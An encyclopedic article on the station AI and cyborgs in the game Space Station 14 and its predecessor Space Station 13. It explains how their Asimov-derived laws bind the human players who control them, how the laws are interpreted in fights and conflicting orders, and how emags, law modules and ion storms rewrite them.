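# Space Station 14: the station AI and its rewritable laws

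## The game, the station AI and how its laws bind a player

Space Station 14 is a free, open-source multiplayer role-playing game in which each player does one job aboard a space station and tries to survive a shift. Volunteers who call themselves the Space Wizards Federation develop it as a remake of the 2003 game Space Station 13. One player takes the job of the station's artificial intelligence, and others control its robots. The AI and robot players must obey a short list of written laws, by default an adaptation of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and the other players have ways to rewrite the list during the game.

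### A shift on the station

The game runs in rounds, each of which is one shift. Players look down on the station from above, and each controls a single character with one of dozens of jobs, such as captain, engineer or clown. The jobs involve work that can go wrong, such as setting up the reactor. The game's Steam page also gives the examples of an asteroid punching a hole in the medical bay and revolutionaries murdering the captain. When things get bad enough, an emergency shuttle comes to take the survivors away.

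Some of the crew are also lying about whom they work for. The station belongs to a fictional corporation, Nanotrasen. A traitor is a player with an ordinary job and secret instructions from Nanotrasen's enemy, the Syndicate, such as to steal something or kill a particular colleague. Nuclear operatives are a Syndicate squad trying to blow up the station, and they have no ordinary jobs. *Progress Report #35* (DrSmugleaf, ike709 and Timrod, June 2022) announced the operatives and a new default mode called Secret, in which the game does not tell players whether they face an enemy, or what kind. So whoever controls a door has to guess whether an engineer asking for access wants to mend a pipe or attack the person inside.

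Different communities run their own servers, and each can change the mechanics, the setting and the rules of conduct, so any rule about the station AI is specific to a server and a date. On the Starlight server, for example, a player needed three hours' experience as a robot before taking the AI job, according to the May 2026 version of Starlight Wiki's *Station AI*.

### From Space Station 13 to Space Station 14

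A hobbyist known as Exadv1 released Space Station 13 in February 2003 on BYOND, a free engine for online games. He wanted to simulate the movement of air. According to Space Station 14 Wiki's *History of Space Station 14*, he first set the game on an Earth-like planet, then moved it into space as an excuse to include vacuum. Soon after the release he added a traitor mode, in which one crew member was a Syndicate agent with orders to assassinate someone, usually the captain. The source code became public in 2008, and communities built their own versions from it. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Have You Played... Space Station 13?* calls the result "a spectrum of wildly different, community-run servers".

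BYOND's limits annoyed nearly everyone, but so many attempts to rebuild the game elsewhere failed that players joked about "The Curse". According to BeeStation's *List of remakes*, developers from Goonstation, one of the main branches of Space Station 13, announced one such attempt in December 2011. They ran out of time for it and published their code in January 2015. Space Station 14 began from that code but stalled within about half a year. In May 2017, a few more Space Station 13 developers revived it instead of starting another remake. According to the Space Station 14 website, the official servers have had players around the clock since late 2021. In *10 Years of Space Station 14*, a January 2025 post, PJB3005, then the project's lead, counted thousands of people playing at once and hundreds of contributors.

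The game's developers wrote its engine, Robust Toolbox, in the programming language C#. The code is released under the permissive MIT licence, and most of the artwork under a Creative Commons licence.

Space Station 14's status on Steam has confused people. The team had promised an immediate download there, but *Progress Report #22*, from June 2020, postponed it until people could play a full round. In February 2021 the developers opened a limited playtest instead of the planned release into early access, Steam's category for unfinished games, and *Progress Report #25* gave no date for a wider release. Prescott (2024), in *Space Station 14 is a modern reimagining* for PC Gamer, originally reported that the game had just launched into early access. The magazine corrected this on 9 June 2024, explaining that the developers had decided the game was not quite ready. In May 2026 the store page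 still read "Coming Soon To Early Access" and offered the playtest on request, and in September 2026 it still listed the main release as forthcoming.

The remake added rule-bound machines in stages. Space Station 14's *Progress Report #32*, which covers February 2022, introduced drones, small builder robots whose single rule was not to interfere with station personnel. By April 2024 players could be cyborgs with three laws about crew members, as a version of the Space Station 14 Wiki from that month shows. By July 2025 the wiki also had a guide to playing the station AI. The wiki calls any player character bound by laws, whether AI or cyborg, a silicon.

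### What the station AI and the cyborgs can do

The station AI sits in a core, a fixed machine in its own room, and sees through the station's cameras. The player moves a viewpoint from camera to camera and can switch on nearby lights, though this can reveal that someone is watching. Space Station 14 Wiki's *Station AI* lists the other tools: a crew monitor, the station's records, a radar view, and remote use of most machines and computers. The AI can also make station-wide announcements and set the alert level, but it cannot call or recall the emergency shuttle from the same control panel.

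Most of the AI's power comes from controlling doors. It can open or close them, and bolt them so that they stay that way. It can also switch on emergency access, which lets everyone through even without the right identity card, or electrify a door so that it shocks people. Bolting a door may protect someone from a murderer or trap them with one. The job was much the same in the older game, Space Station 13, where *AI*, a guide for the Paradise Station server, summarizes it as "tracking people and opening doors".

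The AI hears every department's radio channel but not people talking to one another in a room, so traitors who stay off the radio can plot in view of a camera without being overheard. It can appear as a hologram to talk to someone in person, and the crew can request one. It also shares a private channel, called binary, with the other silicons.

The AI has no hands, however. It can see a wounded engineer in a corridor and open every door between him and the medical bay, but it cannot move him. For that it needs cyborgs, or "borgs", which are mobile robots that players control. A cyborg can go through any door on the station, use computers, open containers and drag things, including people. It needs no air, so it can work in a room that has lost its atmosphere. It cannot pick things up, because tool modules permanently occupy its hands. Its other abilities depend on those modules. For example,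 a medical cyborg may carry bandages and a defibrillator, and an engineering cyborg may carry a power drill.

Cyborgs in turn depend on the crew. According to an August 2025 version of Space Station 14 Wiki's *Cyborg*, only people with access to the science department can unlock a cyborg's maintenance panel, which must be unlocked before they can change its battery or fit new modules. A cyborg with a flat battery moves slowly and loses its tools and its access to doors. Some cyborgs start the shift with an artificial brain. Others use the brain of a dead crew member, so a player whose character died early can return as a cyborg and take orders from former crewmates for the rest of the round.

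### Asimov's laws with one noun changed

Asimov set out his Three Laws in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding*. He credited their formulation to a December 1940 conversation with John W. Campbell, the magazine's editor. Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's stories, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*. Most silicons in Space Station 14 begin the round with a version called Crewsimov, the default lawset. A lawset is the ordered list of laws that a silicon has at a given moment. The Three Laws and Crewsimov compare as follows, clause by clause.

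| | Asimov, 1942 | Crewsimov, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Law 1, prohibition | A robot may not injure a human being | You may not injure a crew member |
| Law 1, duty to act | or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm. | or, through inaction, allow a crew member to come to harm. |
| Law 2, obedience | A robot must obey orders given it by human beings | You must obey orders given to you by crew members, |
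| Law 2, exception | except where such orders would conflict with the First Law. | except where such orders would conflict with the First Law. |
| Law 3, self-preservation | A robot must protect its own existence | You must protect your own existence |
| Law 3, exception | as long as such protection does not conflict with the First or Second Law. | as long as such does not conflict with the First or Second Law. |

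The laws' borrowing from Asimov used to be more obvious. In April 2024 the third law on the Space Station 14 Wiki began "You must protect its own existence", which kept Asimov's "its".

Replacing "human being" with "crew member" makes the laws depend on a person's employment instead of whether they are human. A silicon normally reads employment from the job icon that its display puts beside each person. An intruder without a job has no protection under the first law and no authority under the second, while a traitor with a job has both. Because the two laws share the term, anyone who can change who counts as crew changes both whom the silicon protects and whom it obeys.

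Many of Asimov's plots also depend on quibbles over what counts as "human", or on robots with altered laws, according to SF Encyclopedia. The robot in "Runaround" has a strengthened third law and gets stuck between conflicting priorities. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the first law lacks its clause about inaction.

### A law is a rule for the person playing

In Space Station 14 the laws are text on a player's screen, whereas in Asimov's fiction they govern how a robot's brain works. The control that electrifies a door is available under every lawset, including Crewsimov, and the player has to work out whether the laws allow its use.

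The Space Station 14 Wiki's *Silicon Rules*, in a March 2025 version that names no particular server, treats each law as a roleplay rule for the character who has it, so a player who ignores a law breaks a server rule. Roleplay rules govern how players should act in character, and administrators enforce them as they do the other rules. The laws also take precedence over Space Law, the station's fictional legal code, which silicons may disregard as long as this does not lead to crew harm.

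Unlike the server's other rules, which are the same for everyone, laws can differ between silicons in the same round and can change during play. Players can change them at a computer called the upload console or with a traitor's hacking tool called the emag, and a random event called an ion storm can also change them. A silicon left with no laws may act as a free agent.

If a law is treated as a rule, any crew member could use the second law to order a silicon to misbehave. The Space Station 14 Wiki addresses this by ranking the rules. The core rules come first, and no law can override them, so a silicon must refuse an order to break one. The rules for silicons come next and prevail over the general roleplay rules. If the laws require a silicon to obey an order that breaks a roleplay rule, it obeys, and the player who exploited the law is held responsible for the violation. One of the wiki's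 examples is an order to drag the captain's dead body into space, which a silicon should follow if its laws require it.

For reasons outside the story, a silicon may also ignore an order that would ruin the round for the person playing it, such as an order to do nothing except collect every piece of trash on the station, or never to stop moving. The player may also report the order to the administrators, a recourse Asimov's robots did not have. The second law, as the game applies it, therefore does not require unlimited obedience.

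When two laws conflict, the one higher on the list prevails. In the wiki's example, the first law forbids killing any crew and the second orders the silicon to kill all chefs. The silicon must spare chefs who are crew and kill any who are not, because the second law still applies wherever it doesn't conflict with the first. This rule matters little under Crewsimov, whose second and third laws already contain their own exceptions, but a law that someone adds mid-round may contain none. Occasionally a law at the top of the list has scrambled text instead of a number, and it outranks all the numbered laws.

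Players call it lawyering when someone uses a reasonable reading of a rule that its writer did not intend. Server rules are meant to communicate an intention, and players who lawyer them get little sympathy. Silicon laws, however, are there to be lawyered, according to the Space Station 14 Wiki, and their writers mean the loopholes to be usable. For example, the station AI might see a passenger on camera wearing a Syndicate armoured spacesuit. Security would want to know, but Crewsimov does not mention contraband and a suit cannot injure anyone, so the AI may keep quiet. The guide to the role recommends this because informing security would be "a bit boring".

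A silicon player's interpretation of an unclear law must be one they could reasonably defend, and a player who is unsure can ask an administrator. Once players settle on an interpretation, they must keep to it for as long as they have that character in that round, unless the laws change in a way that affects it. The same rule applies to gaps in the laws. Crewsimov does not specify what to do when two crew members give opposite orders, so the player may choose to follow the latest order or the one from the higher-ranking person, but cannot then switch methods when the other answer would be more convenient.

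## A fight between two crew members: the default laws applied

Suppose a botanist, a traitor with orders to kill a chemist, starts beating her with a fire extinguisher. A cyborg stands a few steps away, the station AI is watching through a camera, and several bystanders are shouting instructions. The cyborg and the AI both have the default laws, Crewsimov. The first law forbids them to injure crew or stand by while crew come to harm. They must also obey crew unless that would break the first law.

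What they should do depends on how the Silicon Rules define the words in those laws. The May 2025 version of the Space Station 14 Wiki's *Server Rules* makes the Silicon Rules binding on Wizard's Den, the game's official servers. The definitions used here come from the March 2025 text, which the wiki still carried unchanged in November 2025.

### Both fighters are crew

The job icon that marks someone as crew comes from the identity card they are wearing, and even passengers have one. Conduct doesn't affect crew status, so the botanist is still crew while he swings the extinguisher, and he would still be crew if he had announced on the radio that he worked for the Syndicate. According to the Space Station 14 Wiki's August 2025 guide to cyborgs, a zombie with a crew icon also counts as crew, as does a nuclear operative carrying an agent ID, a forged card that displays a job.

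The first law therefore protects the attacker as fully as his victim. An obvious way around this is to take his card. A silicon may not do anything that makes someone stop counting as crew, but it may let another player do so. If a janitor pulls the card off the botanist, the cyborg can hit the botanist once his icon disappears. It is less clear whether the cyborg could suggest this to the janitor. The traitor can use the same loophole. If he steals the chemist's card before attacking her, then on a literal reading she is no longer crew, even though the station still employs her, because crew status depends on what the display shows.

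Some Space Station 13 servers use the manifest, the station's list of employees, to decide who counts as crew. Under a June 2026 version of NSV13's *Rules/Silicon Policy*, a person can lose crew status if the law office ends their contract, Central Command sends a message saying so, or command staff delete their record. Silicons may not delete the record. Under Monkestation's May 2024 rules, an AI that deletes a crew member's record breaches the first law. The manifest is harder to tamper with during a fight than an ID card, but looking up a name takes longer than glancing at an icon.

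### Why the cyborg may not hit the botanist

Harm means physical harm unless a law defines it otherwise. If the botanist were only screaming at the chemist, the silicons could ignore her distress. Indirect harm counts as much as direct harm, so a silicon still causes harm if it arranges for a machine to injure someone.

The beating is physical and happening now, so the silicons have a duty to prevent it. The cyborg might be able to end it with one blow, but the Space Station 14 Wiki lists a single hit to stop someone from fighting as an example of what a silicon may not do.

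Crewsimov does not settle whether a silicon may injure one crew member to protect another. Its first law prohibits injuring crew and requires protecting them, but the two parts are joined by "or", and law priority cannot rank parts of the same law. Under the Silicon Rules, when one law both forbids harm and requires preventing it, a silicon may not cause even minor harm to prevent harm, so it may not bruise the botanist even to prevent the chemist's death.

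If the law were split in two, the order of the two laws would decide whether the cyborg could hit the botanist. With "prevent harm to crew" first and "do not harm crew" second, the cyborg would have to hit him if nothing else would stop him. In the reverse order, it could not hit him, which is the result Crewsimov gives. So a lawset's author can change who survives this fight by splitting one sentence in two, without changing what counts as harm or who counts as crew.

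NSV13's looser policy lets a silicon choose the lesser of two evils, on the grounds that silicons serve the crew as a whole and not any single member. For example, a silicon may let security deal however it sees fit with an enemy who is still technically crew. This is closer to what most people would want from a bystander, but it leaves much more to the silicon player's judgement, and it is harder to establish whether a cyborg's blow was the lesser evil than whether the cyborg hit someone.

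The cyborg may not hit back even if the botanist tries to destroy it, because its duty to protect its own existence comes third among its laws.

### What the silicons can do instead

The cyborg can drag the chemist away while the AI opens the doors ahead of her and bolts them behind her. Neither action injures anyone. Electrifying a door to keep the botanist back would probably injure someone, and the Space Station 14 Wiki's July 2025 guide to the station AI warns that shocking doors mostly leads to crew harm.

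The cyborg can also put itself in the way, since the first law does not protect silicons. It has 300 hit points, and after taking 100 points of damage it collapses and can only speak.

Either silicon can call security, which is on the official list of acceptable responses to a fight. This seems to conflict with the rule about indirect harm, because the officers may shoot the botanist. The wiki doesn't explain why the call is still acceptable, but presumably it is because an officer can arrest someone without injuring him. If an officer does harm crew, the guide suggests that the AI may make him put his gun in the bin, though he will hate the AI for it.

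The silicon can also ask the fighters to consent. Silicon players may choose whether voluntary harm counts as harm, and the wiki recommends deciding that it doesn't, so that they can leave boxing matches alone. A silicon that has made this choice, and realises that it cannot stop a fight without hurting someone, may try to persuade the people involved to agree to the fight. If they do, the first law no longer requires it to intervene. The chemist is unlikely to agree to an attack meant to kill her, so the method would work better on two drunks in a bar. Administrators of /tg/station, a large Space Station 13 server, also distinguished between voluntary and forced fights. Their ruling, reproduced in an April 2024 copy of NSV13's *Headmin Rulings*, classes willing fight clubs as self-harm, which silicons should leave alone, and forced fights as harm that they should stop.

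Consent matters again once the chemist reaches the medical bay. Some medicines injure the patient slightly while curing something worse. One is arithrazine, and the guide to cyborgs jokes about the "Silicon crisis" it can cause. On a strict reading, the first law forbids a cyborg to give it, because the law rules out minor harm even to prevent greater harm. If the patient agrees to the treatment, the cyborg may give it, provided that it does not count voluntary harm as harm. For patients who cannot answer, /tg/station's policy, as copied in SS220's *Rules/Silicon Policy* in January 2025, lets silicons assume consent to surgery that heals or revives someone unless the patient objects. Space Station 14's Silicon Rules contain no such presumption, so it is harder to decide there whether a cyborg may treat an unconscious chemist.

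The player must treat voluntary harm consistently. A cyborg that broke up a boxing match earlier in the shift because voluntary harm is still harm cannot later decide that consent makes a beating acceptable.

If the botanist runs away, the silicons also have to choose which harm to prevent. The Silicon Rules rank harm by how immediate and likely it is, and guaranteed immediate harm comes before highly likely future harm. If the chemist is bleeding to death, the cyborg should therefore get her treated before chasing the botanist, even if he will probably attack someone else. Meanwhile, the AI can follow him on camera and warn people in his path.

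A hostage-taker could exploit this ranking of harm. In *Asimov silicons and non-humans*, a discussion on the forum of the Space Station 13 server BeeStation, one player suggested threatening to hit a human unless the AI allowed a change to its laws. The blow would be immediate, while any harm from the new laws, however large, would come later. Another player replied that the server's policy already treats a declared intention to cause immediate harm as immediate harm, so an AI would try to contain the person making the threat.

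### Whose orders count

Everyone in the corridor with a job icon can give the cyborg orders, including the botanist. The botanist tells it to go away, and the janitor tells it to hit the botanist. The second law's exception cancels both orders, because leaving would allow the chemist to come to harm and hitting the botanist would injure him.

Two more orders are harder to reconcile. A doctor tells the cyborg to drag the chemist to the medical bay, and then the captain tells it to stay and block the corridor. If either order would keep the chemist safe, the first law does not determine which to follow, so the player goes by rank or by the latest order, depending on which method they have adopted. Both methods put the captain's order first here, but they would conflict if the doctor had spoken last.

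The AI is watching through a camera and has heard none of this shouting. If the captain used the radio and the doctor did not, the cyborg has heard both orders but the AI has heard only the captain's. Two silicons with identical laws, applying them the same way, can therefore work against each other while each follows its laws correctly, unless the cyborg relays the orders over the binary channel.

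Other servers settle such conflicts differently. Under SS220's copy of the /tg/station policy, a silicon may follow or ignore any of the conflicting orders but must explain the conflict. Monkestation puts the chain of command into the second law, with assistants and prisoners at the bottom, below the silicons. A silicon there may ignore an assistant's order but must still keep the assistant alive.

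Now a passenger asks the AI to let him into the armoury so that he can help. The AI may refuse, because access is likely to lead to harm. The guide to cyborgs also allows a silicon to refuse to open a door for someone on a murder spree. Neither page specifies how likely the harm must be, and almost any open door could lead to someone getting hurt. One /tg/station ruling in NSV13's collection objects to refusals based on "potential future law violations" because they would let silicons refuse nearly any order. SS220's copy of the policy limits such refusals to orders that immediately conflict with a higher law. It does not count opening a door as harmful in itself, even for an antagonist who wants to steal something, but it makes an exception for dangerous rooms, including the armoury, when someone from outside the department asks for access. The AI can keep the passenger out in both games,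 but the /tg/station policy gives its player clearer guidance.

The botanist keeps his authority after the fight. If frightened colleagues call the emergency shuttle, he can order the cyborg to recall it. The wiki lists this among the orders that silicons should follow if their laws require it, along with bolting the airlocks at arrivals and stating their laws. He cannot insist that the cyborg spend the shift collecting every piece of trash or state its laws continuously, although the cyborg's player may do either for fun.

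A silicon must obey an order to recall the shuttle, even though this helps to strand the whole crew, but it can refuse to collect all the trash. Recalling a shuttle takes the player moments, while collecting the trash could take the rest of the round. If the recall breaks a roleplay rule, the botanist is responsible. On /tg/station, the person giving an order is responsible only when the silicon interprets it in good faith. The silicon may misread an order on purpose, but is then responsible for any rules it breaks as a result.

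Players cannot always predict which readings administrators will accept. In *Self-Antag/Station Sabotage*, Footra appealed against an indefinite ban from the official servers. Footra had played a cyborg whose altered laws allowed crew harm and required it to release a trillion snakes. The cyborg sabotaged the station when the crew got in the way, and Footra argued that it would have stopped if anyone had ordered it to. The administrator lifted the ban because this was Footra's first offence in nearly a year. The administrator did not endorse Footra's interpretation, but agreed that the treatment of silicons "could use clarification".

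### If the laws protected humans instead

The default laws on /tg/station keep Asimov's phrase "human being", according to a February 2025 copy of its AI guide on Paradise Station. "Human" there refers to species, and the policy excludes lizard people, moth people, cat people and others who work alongside humans. The table compares whom the first law protects under three sets of rules.

| | Space Station 14, 2025 | /tg/station, January 2025 copy | Monkestation, May 2024 |
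|---|---|---|---|
| Human traitor with a job | Yes | Yes | Yes, if on the manifest |
| Disguised nuclear operative | Yes, if the card shows a job | Yes, until the silicon sees a sign that the operative is not human | No |
| Lizard person with a job | Yes | No | Yes, if on the manifest |
| Human stowaway | No, without a job icon | Yes | No |

If the botanist is a lizard and the chemist is human, the cyborg has no dilemma on /tg/station. The law only forbids injuring humans, so the cyborg can hit the botanist to fulfill its duty to save the chemist. A June 2026 version of BeeStation Wiki's *Lizardperson* warns lizard players that an AI with Asimov's laws will often respond lethally if it finds them harming a human.

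If the chemist is the lizard, the first law gives the silicons no reason to help her. The human botanist can order the AI to bolt the door she is running towards, and the second law would normally require it to obey. She still has some protection, because silicons must follow the server's ordinary limits on conflict where no law applies, but those limits do not require them to rescue her. Even a human chemist could lose the first law's protection, for example by dying or becoming catatonic, because the policy does not count corpses or catatonic people as human.

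Exclusion has one advantage. BeeStation Wiki notes that an AI can open an airlock onto space for a lizard who wants to save someone, because it has no duty to keep the lizard safe. Monkestation allows something similar for its whole crew by exempting harm that people willingly accept. In its example, the AI has to let out an engineer who has a firesuit and a cup of coffee and wants to make a short spacewalk to plug a hole.

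BeeStation's players disagree about whether excluding non-humans improves the game. The player who began the forum discussion argued that Asimov's laws are meant to cause low-level conflict. A human intruder can give the AI a binding order, but a lizard captain cannot. Another player, who often played non-human officers, replied that the only result was AI players being annoying because they could. Space Station 14's official servers ban demeaning other players over their characters' species. Under Crewsimov, a lizard with a job has the same claims on a silicon as a human does.

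The word "human" is also harder to apply than "crew member". Some of BeeStation's AI players judged by appearance and others by medical records, which crew with the right access could edit. One reported getting into trouble with administrators for ignoring the records. Another thought that checking them before every order would take too long, and asked for a display that showed each person's species, the way Space Station 14's display shows each person's job. Such a display would be only as reliable as the information it used. The player who began the discussion remembered gladly playing along with someone who was blatantly not human but wore a sealed suit and an ID set to "Human".

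## One person becomes the only crew member: changing what a law means

Suppose the botanist prepares better by getting an emag, a Syndicate card for tampering with machines, and finding the cyborg before he goes near the chemist. The emag costs a traitor 8 telecrystals, the currency of the Syndicate's secret shop, and also forces open doors and lockers, according to Space Station 14 Wiki's *Cryptographic Sequencer*. On a cyborg, it adds two laws that make the cyborg serve whoever used it.

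The emag works only if the cyborg's maintenance panel is unlocked and open. The botanist has no science access, so he needs a scientist's card, or a scientist who opens the panel to change the battery and then looks away.

### Two new laws around three old ones

The emag leaves the wording of all three Crewsimov laws unchanged, although the cyborg's player sees a message that the previous laws "are TERMINATED". According to the August 2025 guide to cyborgs on the Space Station 14 Wiki, the emag adds one law above these three and one below. Law 0, at the top, limits the crew to the named traitor "and people they designate as such". Law 4, at the bottom, requires the cyborg to keep the crew's orders secret unless this would conflict with an earlier law.

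| Law | Wording | Meaning before the emag | Meaning after the emag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | New | None | Only the botanist and people he names are crew |
| 1 | Unchanged | Do not injure anyone with a job icon, or let them come to harm | Do not injure the botanist or people he names, or let them come to harm |
| 2 | Unchanged | Obey anyone with a job icon, unless Law 1 forbids it | Obey the botanist and people he names, unless Law 1 forbids it |
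| 3 | Unchanged | Protect yourself, unless the crew's safety or orders require otherwise | Protect yourself, unless the safety or orders of the botanist's group require otherwise |
| 4 | New | None | Keep the group's orders secret, unless an earlier law requires otherwise |

In the earlier fight, the first law stopped the cyborg from hitting the botanist, even to save the chemist's life. Now the chemist can order it to kill her, and its laws give it no grounds to refuse. If she fights back, it must protect him and may injure her to do so. It no longer has to obey the captain's orders to stop.

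Law 0 takes away everyone else's protection and lets the botanist decide how the cyborg treats them, but it does not require the cyborg to attack anyone. The guide advises an emagged cyborg to ask its new boss for orders and otherwise act normally, harming people only when he orders it or when his safety depends on it.

If the botanist names an accomplice, that person gains the same protection and authority as the botanist, so a traitor who distrusts his partner would do better to name nobody. The botanist could not then order the cyborg to get rid of the accomplice, and if the two gave opposite orders, the cyborg's player would have to choose between them by whatever method that player had already adopted.

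Law 4 also has a limit, because Law 1 comes first. If the botanist secretly orders the cyborg to take him somewhere and gets trapped there, and only a rescue team can reach him, the cyborg must reveal the order.

### Three true laws that mislead the crew

Crew who suspect a cyborg can order it to state its laws, and under Crewsimov it must obey. The cyborg's player has a button that announces the laws aloud or over the radio. After the emag, the captain no longer counts as crew, so the cyborg doesn't have to answer. The guide recommends stating only Laws 1 to 3, which look like the default lawset and "should help ward off suspicion".

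The cyborg has all three laws and will follow them. The captain hears that it may not injure a crew member and assumes that this includes him. He could ask who counts as crew, but the cyborg is free to lie to him. In Space Station 13, the AI's controls make it easy to leave laws out. The Paradise Station guide describes a menu where the player selects which laws to announce, and the AI states those as if it had no others.

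Strictly, Law 4 covers only the botanist's orders, not the existence of Law 0. The player also sees a message with the emag that includes an instruction not to reveal Syndicate agents, but this message is not a law. The botanist can remove the doubt by making secrecy about Law 0 his first order. In *Emagged borg ghost roles*, a thread on the game's official forum, one player reported that a new player in an emagged cyborg stated Law 0 out loud and the traitor "was almost caught". Another user suggested making altered laws stand out more on the screen, but thought little could be done for players who announce their laws without reading them.

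On some Space Station 13 servers, the emag replaces the old laws. NSV13 gives the cyborg a Law 0 that defines who is a Syndicate agent, followed by laws about protecting and obeying "syndicate agents". Anyone who heard those laws would know what had happened, so the cyborg would have to make up an answer when asked for its laws. Starlight, a Space Station 14 server, has a wooden emag whose effect is also hard to hide. According to the May 2026 version of Starlight Wiki, its laws count only comrades as crew and require the cyborg to address them as comrades.

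A cyborg's laws belong to its chassis, or body, and the ordinary Space Station 14 emag changes that chassis permanently. The crew can undo the emag's effect on the cyborg only by moving its brain into a new chassis. The old chassis remains dangerous, because any other brain put into it also becomes the botanist's servant. The cyborg will not volunteer for the transfer, since silicons may not willingly accept a change to their laws, even one that restores the original laws.

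### Commands and definitions

A new definition of "crew" can work from the bottom of the list as well as from the top, where Law 0 is. Law priority decides between laws that contradict each other, and a definition of "crew" does not contradict a command to protect crew. Under the March 2025 Silicon Rules on the Space Station 14 Wiki, a law that redefines a term changes the meaning of both earlier and later laws. Priority matters for definitions only when two laws define the same term differently.

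The rules include an example with four laws and two invented characters, Urist McHands and Urist McSlime:

1. Obey orders from crew.
2. Only Urist McHands is crew.
3. Only Urist McSlime is crew.
4. You may not harm crew.

Law 1 requires the AI to obey the crew but doesn't define "crew". Job icons would normally determine who counts, but here Law 2 limits the crew to one person, so Law 1 now means "obey orders from Urist McHands". Law 3 defines "crew" differently. The two definitions conflict, and Law 2 ranks higher, so Law 3 has no effect. Law 4 also uses Law 2's definition, so it protects only McHands.

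The silicon must hit McSlime if McHands orders it to. It must even hit McHands if he asks, because this list ranks obedience above the ban on harm. Swapping Laws 2 and 3 would put McSlime in charge without changing either command.

Under the /tg/station policy, in the January 2025 copy by SS220, commands such as "Do X" and definitions such as "Only P is Q" can each conflict only with others of the same kind.

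Changing what a law means matters to anyone who can add a law only at the bottom of the list. BeeStation Wiki's *AI modules*, a guide to the items that change laws in Space Station 13, gives the example of a fifth law that reads "This law overwrites all other laws." The AI ignores it because a law's rank depends on its position, not its text. NSV13 also treats such a law as invalid. But a fifth law can redefine "human", which leaves the first law in force but changes whom it protects.

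Some of BeeStation's modules combine a definition with a command. Safeguard protects a named person and adds that people who threaten that person "are not human and must be eliminated". An order to kill humans would fail by itself because the first law, which ranks higher, forbids it. If the module also defines the targets as not human, the two laws do not conflict. The Protect Station module does the same to anyone the AI sees damaging the station. According to the Paradise Station guide, this allows the AI to kill people who break a window.

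Space Station 14's Nutimov lawset works in a similar way. The crew is the shell of a nut, and anyone who threatens the nut is a squirrel, which the silicon must deal with by any means necessary. The botanist could lose his crew status under Nutimov by attacking someone, whereas nothing he does under Crewsimov affects it.

### The One Human module

The emag's Law 0 has a close precedent in Space Station 13. That game's One Human module gives the AI a Law 0 that makes one named person the only human. On BeeStation, the module is ordinary equipment and starts each round in the room where players change the AI's laws.

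The module's high rank protects its definition from rival ones. If someone later adds a lower law making the captain the only human, that law has no effect, like the one about McSlime. The module doesn't need the high rank to get around the first law, since a definition further down would also work.

A definition also works only if the other laws use the word it redefines. The version in Yogstation-13's *AI modules* makes the named person "the only human and the only crew member", so it works whether the AI's laws protect humans or crew. BeeStation's version mentions only humans, but the default laws on its medium-roleplay server refer to crew, so on a literal reading the module would change nothing there. According to Starlight Wiki, the emag on Starlight redefines "crew and AI", which would also affect any law about obeying the AI.

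An AI that receives the One Human law is almost always working for a traitor, according to the February 2025 copy of the Paradise Station guide. The guide recommends that the AI keep the law secret and message its new master privately. It also advises against immediately burning down the station, because the traitor probably has a plan. NSV13's guide warns that a player who tells the excluded crew about the change may be banned from the job. Administrators therefore help enforce secrecy there, whereas the Space Station 14 emag includes a law about it.

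### False facts about what people need

A law can also change what the AI believes about humans without changing who counts as human. According to NSV13's guide, laws define an AI's perception of reality. If a new law states that humanoids need plasma to live, the AI must accept this, although plasma is a toxic, flammable gas. The guide tells the player to start flooding the station with plasma, and to ask an administrator in the meantime if the law might break the server's rules.

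If humans need plasma and the air contains none, the AI would break the first law by letting them suffocate, so it has to pump plasma in. Unlike One Human, which lets the AI kill people by removing their protection, the plasma law leaves everyone protected and causes the AI to kill them while trying to keep them alive.

Space Station 13's Oxygen Is Toxic module uses the same method. It states that oxygen poisons humans and requires the AI to purge the oxygen and stop anyone from restoring it. Without the false fact, the first law would override the command to purge. The module adds that extreme cold is the best treatment for oxygen damage. An AI that sees people collapsing can therefore conclude that they have breathed too much oxygen and make the station colder. Paradise Station's guide suggests that an AI with little knowledge of the air system open all the airlocks to space.

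A law can also make a false claim about harm. BeeStation's Quarantine module forbids the AI to let anyone leave the station, and states that "it is impossible to harm a human while preventing them from leaving". An AI with this law could electrify the doors to the escape shuttle and still believe it was obeying the first law.

Under the Plasma Flood lawset, which BeeStation Wiki and Yogstation-13 both reproduce, living things must breathe plasma and must not breathe oxygen. The last law makes the AI treat shouts of "AI ROGUE" as compliments on its work, so complaints that might otherwise persuade it that something had gone wrong only encourage it.

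In *So much blood!* (2013), a MetaFilter discussion, a commenter called Pope Guilty recalled a favourite story in which someone rewrote the AI "to believe that humans breathe helium". The anecdote is second-hand. Pope Guilty had tried the game once, preferred reading other people's stories about it, and did not mention how the round ended.

Space Station 14's Silicon Rules let laws redefine terms, including "harm", but have no separate rule about false facts. A silicon would clearly have to follow a law that counted breathing oxygen as harm. A law stating that people need plasma would be less clear, so the player would have to choose an interpretation they could defend.

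### When an ion storm changes the laws first

Ion storms can give both the station AI and cyborgs strange laws that nobody wrote. On the Space Station 14 server Delta-V, an announcement warns the crew to check AI-controlled equipment for errors. According to Delta-V Wiki's *Random Events*, a storm may replace the whole lawset, shuffle its order, remove a law or create one. A new law either replaces an old one or appears separately with scrambled text instead of a number. The game builds it from one of 37 types, each with many variations.

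Paradise Station's guide gives two example laws from Space Station 13. "THE CAPTAINS ARE NOW THIRTY WET JANITORS" is harmless, but "THE STATION MUST EAT INTELLIGENT PLASMA TO SURVIVE" may be harmful.

Shuffling the laws can change what they mean, even though each keeps its wording. If an ion storm moves Crewsimov's law about obedience above the ban on injuring crew, the obedience law's exception still refers to "the First Law", but the obedience law is now first on the list. One player could reasonably conclude that crew members may order the cyborg to kill other crew members, while another could decide that the exception still refers to the ban on injury. The Space Station 14 Wiki warns that ion storms are often meant to cause confusion.

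An ion storm can also end an emagged cyborg's loyalty to its traitor. In Space Station 14, a new law with a scrambled number would override even Law 0. If that law made the chef the only crew member, the cyborg would have to protect and obey the chef instead of the botanist. On BeeStation, Law 0 outranks ion laws, so an AI with One Human would stay loyal.

If the storm comes before the emag, the traitor may not gain full control of the cyborg. The emag adds only Law 0 and Law 4, and it relies on Laws 1 to 3 to make the cyborg protect and obey him. If a storm has replaced Law 2 with a demand for eighty toilets, the cyborg will protect him but need not follow his orders. If the storm has removed Law 1, the cyborg will obey him but may let him die. The captain will also be able to tell that the laws aren't Crewsimov by asking to hear them. The Space Station 13 emag avoids these problems because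 it supplies its own versions of Laws 1 to 3.

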